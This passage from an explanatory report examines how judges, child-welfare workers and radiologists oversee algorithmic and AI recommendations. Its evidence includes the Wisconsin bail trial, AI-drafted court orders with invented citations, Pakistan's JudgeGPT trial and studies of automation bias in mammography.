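A difference this small could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the facts of each case, found no significant change in either kind of error. The preprint reports the same for missed hearings and violent arrests. But the counts in the table have a margin of error of about seven points in each direction. The trial therefore makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, but the PSA could still have prevented or caused several errors per hundred cases.

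The method also assumes that the PSA affected people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. The judge could order other conditions, such as monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis does not account for. If the PSA led the judge to order more monitoring, that monitoring might have prevented arrests even when the bail decision stayed the same.

The trial also defines a correct decision narrowly. The method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail prevents the crime. Police still arrested 110 of the 481 people given cash bail. The trial therefore measures how well the judge identified risky people rather than how much good the bail did.

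### What the score would have done alone

The PSA did not make the decision in any part of the trial, but staff had calculated its recommendation in every case, so the researchers knew what decision it would have led to on its own.

The score and the judge can only differ in accuracy where they disagree. Among cases without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour is on record. The judge gave cash bail to another 89 people for whom the PSA recommended signature bonds, and nobody knows what they would have done on those bonds. Suppose, for illustration, that 130 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Following the PSA would have meant unnecessary cash bail for all 130 and would have spared at most 89 others from it, so it would have produced at least 41 more false positives than the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael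 and colleagues narrow the range further by combining information from both groups.

Researchers found that using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. It is unclear whether it would have produced more or fewer false negatives.

The evidence is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that replacing the judge with the score gives worse results. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues can conclude that the judge did better only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in an arrest. If the two errors are equally bad, the data do not show whether the judge or the score did better. The case for the judge is stronger on violent arrests, where the threshold in the preprint is 0.35, so the judge comes out ahead even for someone who thinks a violent arrest is more than twice as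 bad as an unnecessary cash bail. The PSA score did not come out clearly ahead at any ratio they tried.

The problem may be how the county set up the recommendations. James Greiner, who helped lead the trial, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the algorithm seemed to be "set to be too harsh". It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 per cent. A more lenient formula based on the same scores might have matched the judge or done better.

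This also helps to reconcile the trial with the New York simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a program did much better than judges at the same release rate. The New York comparison tests only whether the program or the judges rank defendants better, while the Wisconsin comparison also counts the county's choice of cutoff against the PSA. The two algorithms were also very different.

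Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide each case. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. But they tested one older model with one set of instructions and no police account of the arrest, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Only one judge

The trial covered the hearings of a single judge, according to the Harvard Gazette. This is not obvious from the research papers, which sometimes refer to "judges", as do Dyevre and Shahvaroughi in their summary of the trial.

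Nearly two thousand cases give a reasonable picture of how this judge responded, but even many more cases from the same courtroom would not show how much other judges differ. A judge who already predicts well has little to gain from a checklist, while one who overreacts to the current charge might gain a lot.

### Judges who override well

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They asked whether each judge's overrides made the decisions better or worse.

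An invented example shows how their measure works. A judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release, and they agree on releasing 70. The measure compares the ten defendants only the judge released with the ten only the algorithm would have released. If three of the judge's ten miss court and two of the algorithm's ten would have, the judge's overrides have produced one extra missed hearing. The judge detained the algorithm's ten, so the researchers had to estimate how many of them would have missed court, using cases from more lenient judges, as in the New York study.

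In the 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reported that about 90 per cent of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, but that is only about six people, so any explanation of what makes them better is tentative.

The researchers looked for an explanation in details the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these details to a model helped it predict the better judges' decisions but not those of the weaker judges. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an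 out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

Judges therefore need more than extra information to improve on the algorithm. Both groups had information it lacked, but the better judges seem to have picked out the relevant facts (U in the earlier notation), while the weaker ones gave weight to noise (ε). An out-of-state address misleads judges, perhaps because it looks like a good reason to fear that someone will disappear. A court that simply tells judges to consider the whole person could encourage both helpful and harmful overrides.

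The result also makes the average a poor guide to policy. A ban on overrides would improve decisions by most of these judges but worsen decisions by the best ones. One cannot use the Wisconsin judge's results to decide how much discretion other judges should have without knowing where that judge would rank among the 62.

### A tool that showed the wrong scores

Neither study shows what people do when the score is wrong because of a technical fault. Evidence on this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's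 approval.

For more than a year after the launch, faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real values, so workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Researchers could not ethically have set up such an experiment with real children.

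Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of those that should have been scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Their concern was usually justified, since after investigating, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases but in only 15 per cent of the rest.

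Workers coped less well with scores that were too high. Of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, they sent 57 per cent for investigation, somewhat less than the 66 per cent for all cases with that label. This may be partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label, which made it easier to follow a wrong one.

The workers need not have realised that any score was wrong, because listening to the caller could have been enough to make them more worried about the underestimated cases. As a group, though, they did use the tool. After its launch, the share of cases sent for investigation stayed at about 45 per cent overall but rose from 58 to 71 per cent among those that deserved the mandatory label. The workers seem to have combined the score with their own reading of the case, which protected many families from the fault.

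De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why this worked. Workers still had the call itself and the original records, which contained the correct facts that the tool was missing. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. And the tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have revealed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The study could not test any of these reasons. The one about training is the most worrying, because every year fewer workers will have done the job without the tool, and Bainbridge had the same fear about factory operators.

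Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland offers a rough parallel. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Judges, too, apparently catch some errors and let others through, depending partly on the direction of the error.

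### Why laboratory results look different

In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, ordinary people predicted defendants' behaviour from short descriptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. Green and Chen also found that participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

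In Wisconsin, by contrast, the risk score had no clear effect on the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and the judge did at least as well as the score on most measures. The hotline workers partly corrected a fault that the tool could not detect.

One reason for the difference is that the two groups had different information. The laboratory participants had only recorded facts of the kind that the algorithm used, with no caller to listen to or police account to read, so when they departed from the advice they were unlikely to add anything except noise. The hotline workers had a separate source of information, which was correct where the tool's was false. They were also trained, whereas the laboratory participants were amateurs. The laboratory results are therefore a reason for concern about reviewers who see only a summary of the software's inputs, but they are a poor guide to how well a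 judge who reads the whole file will do.

Even these amateurs did not always follow the algorithm. In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases. Green and Chen's participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed the algorithm, so on average they relied on it too little.

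### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. They point to frequent overrides, to the null result in Wisconsin and to the declining influence of the sentencing tool in Virginia. They add that researchers need to follow judges for longer.

They are right that judges do not defer to the score in every case. If the judge in Wisconsin had simply deferred to the risk score, agreement would have been close to 100 per cent. But automation bias can do harm even when it is occasional, and their evidence against occasional bias is much weaker.

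Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the published counts, judges agreed with it in 75.5 per cent of those cases. The 70 per cent figure is from cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, so most of the agreement was not due to the advice.

Blind deference in some cases could have produced the rest. Suppose that the judge copied the recommendation without thinking in a share k of cases and ignored it in all the others, where agreement stayed at 69.9 per cent. Then:

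0.755 = k + (1 − k) × 0.699

This gives a k of about 0.19. A judge who copied the printout in about one case in five would have produced the observed agreement, but so would a judge who read every printout carefully and changed a few decisions for good reasons.

The error rates cannot distinguish between these two judges either. Suppose the PSA alone made ten more errors per hundred cases than the judge. A judge who copied it in a random 19 per cent of cases would then make about two more errors per hundred. The trial's margin of error was about seven per hundred, so this much blind deference could have gone undetected.

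As in Virginia, an average effect of zero may conceal opposite changes. In Wisconsin, the share of women who received a signature bond was 79 per cent without the PSA and 84 per cent with it. Among men, it was 74 per cent without and 72 per cent with. Imai and colleagues treat this as suggestive at most, partly because only 400 of the cases involved women. If the pattern is real, the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women whatever their risk, which looks like a mistake, and harsher toward men who were in fact risky, which looks like an improvement.

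The decline in Virginia doesn't show whether judges checked the advice when they did follow it, because a judge who rarely uses a tool may still use it uncritically.

The studies also cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American checklists, and judges might defer more to a more accurate tool. The wider literature doesn't settle the question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts and other agencies adopted risk instruments, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

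The field evidence is good reason to reject the claim that judges do whatever the score suggests, but it doesn't show that they notice when the score is wrong. To find out whether they do, a court would need to analyse its own past scoring errors, as the Allegheny researchers did.

### How many warnings a judge sees

The Wisconsin analysis assumes that showing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu argue that such assumptions are unsafe. How people respond to a recommendation depends partly on the others they have seen, so the design of an experiment can change the effect it measures.

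One example is the number of people a tool flags as risky. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released without payment. With a high threshold, the tool flags ten people, six of whom would miss court. Warnings are rare, so the judge takes them seriously and sets cash bail for 80 per cent of the people flagged, which covers about five of the six. With a lower threshold, the tool flags 35 people, 14 of whom would miss court. If the judge still acted on 80 per cent of warnings, cash bail would cover about 11 of the 14. But warnings are now routine, and the judge acts on only 35 per cent of them, so cash bail again covers about five people who would miss court.

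| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 10 | 35 |
| Flagged people who would miss court | 6 | 14 |
| Share of warnings the judge acts on | 80% | 35% |
| Cash bail for people who would miss court | 5 | 5 |
| Cash bail for people who would not | 3 | 7 |

These numbers are invented, and a judge might instead come to see cash bail as normal because the tool recommends it so often. Either way, knowing the tool's accuracy is not enough to predict the effect of a new threshold.

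A judge might also learn the PSA's rule from the printouts and apply it in cases without one. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. Imai and colleagues looked for this spillover by testing whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a PSA on the previous hearing day, and they found no sign of it. But in their simulations, the test reliably detected only an effect large enough to nearly triple the odds of a harsher decision, and it was not designed to detect learning over several months.

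The same problem makes it hard to predict what would happen if Dane County gave its judges the PSA in every case. During the trial, half of the cases came without a printout, so the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail in about 18 per cent of all the cases analysed. With a printout in every case, that share would have been 36 per cent.

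## What goes unchecked when AI writes text for judges?

A judge who receives a PSA report can compare its nine answers with the rap sheet in a few minutes. A draft order from a generative assistant may contain sixty separate statements about the parties, the evidence and the law, and any of them could be false. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the draft contains at least one error is then:

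1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

A tool can be very accurate sentence by sentence and still produce drafts that often contain a mistake. In an invented example, a reviewer who catches four errors in five would still pass a faulty draft about 11 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any long document.

A draft also comes with a conclusion. A risk score leaves the judge to decide what to do about the risk, but a draft that grants a motion already gives reasons for granting it. A judge who reads the draft before the parties' own briefs may confirm that every sentence is true without asking whether other true sentences would support the opposite result. The size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the view she would have formed without the draft.

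Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. The PSA form has nine fixed questions, so a blank is obvious. A one-page summary of a forty-page brief has to leave most of the brief out, and it reads just as smoothly if it omits the argument that the claim came too late. The judge can check a statement in the summary by opening the page it came from, but to find a missing argument she has to read the brief, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

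### How many judges use these tools?

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 in four types of American federal court. Of the 112 who replied, 38.4 per cent had never used any of the twelve listed AI tools in their work, 19.6 per cent used one rarely, 19.6 per cent monthly and 22.4 per cent weekly or daily.

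These percentages are rough because only 69 users and 43 non-users replied, while 390 judges did not. The share of users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of those 390 used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but having a strong interest in AI, or something to hide about it, may have affected whether judges replied. Only six appeal judges replied, which is too few to describe that group.

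Legal research was the most common use of AI. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* reports that 30 per cent of judges used AI for legal research and 15.5 per cent for document review. For the clerks and interns in their chambers, the judges gave figures of 39.8 and 16.7 per cent. Those figures could be too low, because judges can report only the staff use they know about.

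Many chambers had given their staff little guidance. About a third of the judges permitted AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, 17.6 per cent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. When Jaitley and colleagues asked about training, 45.5 per cent said that court administrators had not provided any. The published findings cover use, policy and attitudes, but not how often anyone checked the tools' output.

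### Two orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued his in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued a temporary restraining order, which a judge can impose before hearing a case in full. The Magnolia Tribune reported that it stopped a new state law from taking effect.

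Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees the courts, asked both judges for an explanation. The table shows the errors he listed in his letters to Neals (Grassley, 2025) and Wingate (Grassley, 2025), along with the accounts that Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) sent to the courts' administrative office in reply.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Order issued | 30 June | 20 July |
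| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draft from public documents in the case |
| Errors | Quotations that the defendants and past decisions did not contain; wrong outcomes for past cases | Wrong parties; misquoted statute; unsupported facts; declarations by four people not in the case |
| Who objected | Defence lawyers, after 22 days | The state's lawyers, after two days |
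| Changes since | Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting; stricter review | Independent review by a second clerk; printed copies of cited cases |

Both judges wrote that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and that an early draft had reached the public record without that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". Neither explained how the draft got there or said whether he had read it first. These cases differ from the cockpit experiments, in which people supervised the software but checked it too seldom, because here the review apparently did not happen at all. Staff may have grown complacent because earlier drafts had been sound, but the letters contain no evidence of that. The letters also share several sentences almost word for word, which suggests some coordination and makes them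 weaker evidence than two independent accounts.

Neals did not explain where one of the invented quotations came from, in which the company supposedly said that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Legal research would not normally supply a claim about the facts of the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes both orders as drafted by staff with AI, but Neals admitted only that AI was used for research.

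Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. In October, he wrote that he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is hard to accept because the order misquoted the statute and referred to evidence from people who were not in the case. Grassley pointed out that in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities got into a brief.

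The new safeguards address only some of the errors. Printing every cited case would expose an invented precedent, but the faults that Grassley listed in Wingate's order concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. A second clerk would catch those only by comparing the draft with the court file. In New Jersey, the intern had already broken an unwritten ban in chambers and a strict policy at the law school. A written ban is clearer, but it still relies on people to obey it, and review catches the work of those who do not. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought the ban was a mistake and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

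In both cases, lawyers found the errors after the order had come out. In Mississippi this took two days, perhaps because anyone involved would notice that the names were wrong. The New Jersey errors took longer to find, and some of them required a lawyer to read the past decisions. Both cases had well-resourced lawyers with a reason to look. If the same errors had been in a default judgment in Los Angeles, where the defendant usually never appears, probably nobody would have complained.

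### Twelve faulty references in Johannesburg

A South African case shows in more detail which errors survive a quick check. In July 2026, Wright (2026) dismissed a divorced father's appeal in *FJL v TGO*, a dispute over where his two children should go to school. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily on the High Court, had ordered that the children stay at their private school, and in a later judgment put that order into effect while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers told the appeal court that the later judgment was full of faulty references.

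Judge Opperman, who agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, listed them. The opinion refers to eleven discrepancies, but its list has twelve entries, which fall into these groups.

| Kind of error | Entries | What a reader finds on looking it up |
|---|---|---|
| Real case, wrong reference or garbled name | 8 | A different judgment, or nothing |
| Quotation with words from another judgment | 3 | The right case, but some or all of the words come from elsewhere |
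| Invented case | 1 | Nothing under any reference |

The invented case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, is the most embarrassing error and the easiest to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. The three faulty quotations are more dangerous because the cases exist and the references lead to them. A clerk who only confirmed that each citation was real would have passed all three. The clerk would have had to compare each quotation with the original judgment to catch the errors.

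The judgment also attributed some of the faulty references to the mother's junior barrister, who had not supplied them. A reader might therefore have assumed that a lawyer had already checked those cases. Both legal teams agreed that the errors were real, and a librarian at the local society of advocates and a court researcher confirmed them.

The court did not find that the acting judge had used AI. Wright declined to discuss the matter, and a second judge agreed with Wright. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. Opperman referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers. A careless person working from bad notes could make some of the same mistakes, such as mixing up two judgments with the same name.

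All three judges upheld the order. Opperman re-examined the question using real authorities and reached the same result, mainly because the father had caused the crisis when he stopped paying the fees and a move would harm the children. The acting judge's decision was therefore defensible, but its references did not support it. India's Supreme Court had taken a much stricter view four weeks earlier, in a decision that Opperman quotes. It held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is no ruling at all, even if the precedents did not affect the result.

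### A judge who disclosed his use of AI

Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that Christopher McNall, a part-time judge in a British tax tribunal, disclosed his use of AI in a 2025 decision. He had to decide whether the tax authority should hand over documents to a group of taxpayers, and he summarised the papers with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through a private system that the judiciary provides. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool.

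McNall also said the case suited this approach because the arguments were all in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth. These conditions make a summary easier to check, because everything it should contain is in a limited set of papers. The parties can also check whether the decision deals with each point in their submissions, and they will look harder after learning that the judge worked from a summary.

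Readers have only the judge's own account of his checking, and he did not say how he satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate. But unlike the parties in the American cases, the taxpayers knew which tool the judge had used and for what.

These cases do not show how often judges miss errors in AI-written text. To calculate a failure rate, one would need to know how many orders courts have prepared with AI and how many of those contain errors, including unnoticed ones. Two faulty American orders could have come from a hundred AI-assisted orders or from a hundred thousand. The known cases are also unusual, because failures become public when an opponent spots them, and successes mostly when a judge chooses to mention them.

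### A randomised trial in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) provide much broader evidence from Pakistan in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judicial academy and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The judges had volunteered and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a request, the software searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes for matching words and adds the ten best passages to the request. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to those passages. As with the Los Angeles assistant, these links make an answer easier to check but do not guarantee that it is right.

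The targeted course taught judges how to use JudgeGPT and warned them about invented citations. It had six 90-minute evening lectures, with practical assignments. The general course covered technology and law but did not teach judges to use the tool. The last two columns show average use per judge 40 weeks after the judges got access.

| Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Judges | Logins | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
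| Yes | Targeted | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | Over 200 |
| Yes | General | 180 | About 20 | Under 50 |
| No | General | 182 | – | – |

Training therefore made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. But in a follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges without access to it said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The share was 13 percentage points higher in the group with targeted training. So the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

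#### More cases resolved

Court records in Pakistan count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts according to the share of their judges who received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. They estimated that a district in which every judge did so would resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, the share was about 20 per cent:

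0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases

The average district resolved about 29,200 cases a year, so this is a rise of 6.3 per cent.

The estimate combines the effects of the tool and the course. The records end in December 2024, and the other two groups did not start their courses until February 2025, so there is no way yet to tell how much of the rise came from JudgeGPT itself.

The rise is also surprisingly large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases. Judges in the trial had been deciding an average of 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 more. Yet judges with targeted training sent an average of only a little over 20 prompts a month, fewer than the number of extra cases. The figure is not impossible, because one good template can serve many cases and the course may have improved working habits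 that the software did not record. But something else could account for part of the rise.

Districts with many trained judges may have differed from the others. Chance determined which volunteers got the tool, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more trained judges had looked similar to the rest before 2024, and that the rise remained when they left out any one region. These checks make a real increase more likely, but they do not explain its size.

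Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working longer on research or administration, so if they resolved more cases, they probably spent less time on each. This is a clear benefit if the tool saved them typing and searching, but a danger for oversight if they read less of the file.

#### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Mehmood and colleagues used the number of appeals to check whether the quality of decisions had fallen. Appeals averaged about 19 for every 1,000 resolved cases. In a district where a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, the rate was lower by less than 0.2 appeals per 1,000. This difference could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. But there was no sign of a surge in appeals against bad decisions.

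The appeal rate is a weak measure of whether judges caught the tool's errors, because an error leads to an appeal only if the losing side notices it, believes it affected the result, and has the money and patience to appeal. A litigant without a lawyer may accept an invented precedent because the judge cited it. About 98 per cent of resolved cases in these courts led to no appeal, and nobody examined them for mistakes.

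The appeal rate can also fall without any improvement in quality. Suppose a district resolves 1,000 cases, 19 of which lead to appeals, and then uses the time it saves to close 63 more simple cases that nobody appeals. The rate drops from 19 to about 18 per 1,000. That fall is several times larger than the one in the trial, so a change in the mix of cases could easily hide a small rise in mistakes.

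The results of appeals would be more informative than the number filed, but Pakistan's higher courts are slow, and there are no useful figures yet on how many of these decisions they have reversed. Even reversal figures would miss many errors. In Johannesburg, the appeal court upheld an order that rested partly on an invented case, so that order would appear as a success in the statistics.

#### Better writing is not proof of checking

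The second test of quality used roughly 4,000 opinions that participating judges submitted from before and after their courses. A language model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It preferred the later one in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42 per cent for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

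This is mildly encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance, and the analysis covered only 259 of the 1,559 judges. The judges also supplied the opinions themselves and may have sent in their better work.

The measures also reward qualities that AI-written text usually has. An opinion can be clear and well organised while describing evidence that nobody gave. Neither readability scores nor a comparison of two opinions without the case files would reveal this. Mehmood and colleagues also counted each opinion's references to statutes and past cases, but an invented case adds to that count just as a real one does. To find out whether judges had caught the tool's mistakes, someone would have to look up the citations and compare the stated facts with the record, as the law students did in the Los Angeles audit.

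#### How training changed what judges asked for

The records of judges' prompts are the most direct evidence of how they divided the work with the tool. Nearly 60 per cent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the point and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to do substantive legal work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an opinion with little direction.

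That last group is a minority, but for a judge who sent 200 prompts, it would still mean about 40 requests for the tool to do some of the judging. The prompts do not show whether judges rejected the answers, used them to challenge their own views, or pasted them into judgments. The main results also do not include how often judges opened the footnotes.

Judges with targeted training, as their course had recommended, used the tool more to improve text and summarise documents, and less for open legal questions, than judges who had the tool but only general training. An answer to an open question such as "when can a court cancel bail?" takes a lot of work to verify, because the judge has to search for the law herself to check that the answer is right and complete. If she asks the tool to tidy a paragraph she has written, she knows what she meant and can compare the two versions in a minute.

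Summaries are a less obvious improvement. Invented facts are easier to catch in a summary than in an answer to an open question, because the judge can compare the summary with the documents, but omissions remain hard to spot. The training therefore steered judges away from open questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and partly towards summaries, which are also hard to verify because the most likely error is a missing fact rather than a false one. A judge who had already read the file would probably notice the omission, but the trial did not record whether judges read the file before asking for the summary, or at all.

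## What happens when doctors oversee AI recommendations?

Nobody knows how many mistakes the Pakistani judges let through, because few court decisions have a correct answer that researchers can look up. Medical cases more often have one, so researchers can show a radiologist a scan whose correct reading they already know, add a wrong recommendation from software, and count how often the radiologist accepts it.

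Hospitals adopted decision-support systems for much the same reasons as courts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that about 12 million American adults, or one in twenty, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Breast screening is especially prone to lapses. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, so the work resembles Mackworth's clock test. *Why we still miss breast cancers* attributes some missed cancers to fatigue, time pressure and phone messages, and recommends AI as a second reader because it does not tire.

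Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Germany's does, and it still found only about 70 per cent of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) went back to the mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancer appeared after a clear result, and radiologists could see signs of it in 37 (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). Hindsight makes such signs easier to spot, so a careful reader would probably have caught fewer than 37 at the time.

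### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from MASAI, a trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, with the software's findings to help them.

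Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines their results with an earlier analysis of the same trial, as Sánchez reports them.

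| Result | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | – | 44% less |

*AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement from Lund University, which ran the trial, presents the drop in interval cancers as a further benefit. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial established only that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI. That is still a good result, because the system needed little more than half as much reading.

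The benefit of the extra detection to patients is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and MASAI did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

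MASAI also measured only the combined performance of radiologists and software, so it does not show how often the radiologists noticed when the software was wrong.

### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The percentages below are the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* also reports them.

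| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. But the drop is measured against readings made with correct advice, and some radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images without any suggestion, so wrong advice did not necessarily cause all of it. The suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, far more often than those of real products. A more accurate tool would mislead radiologists less often, although they might be less ready for its rare mistakes.

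In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable on their own, but only 23 per cent when they saw the false mark. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63 per cent. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

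Experience seems to protect people less when the software misses something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which ten British screening readers looked at 60 mammograms. On the 14 where the software had missed a cancer, the readers typically detected 71 per cent of the cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. But on images where the software flagged something harmless, they were more often correct with AI than without it.

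The eye-tracking data may help explain the drop in detection. On images where the AI missed a cancer, readers using it fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without it. This rate fell by only about 6 per cent, while detection fell by nearly half. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which would be closer to deference than to inattention. The data cover ten readers and 14 such images, so this is only a possibility.

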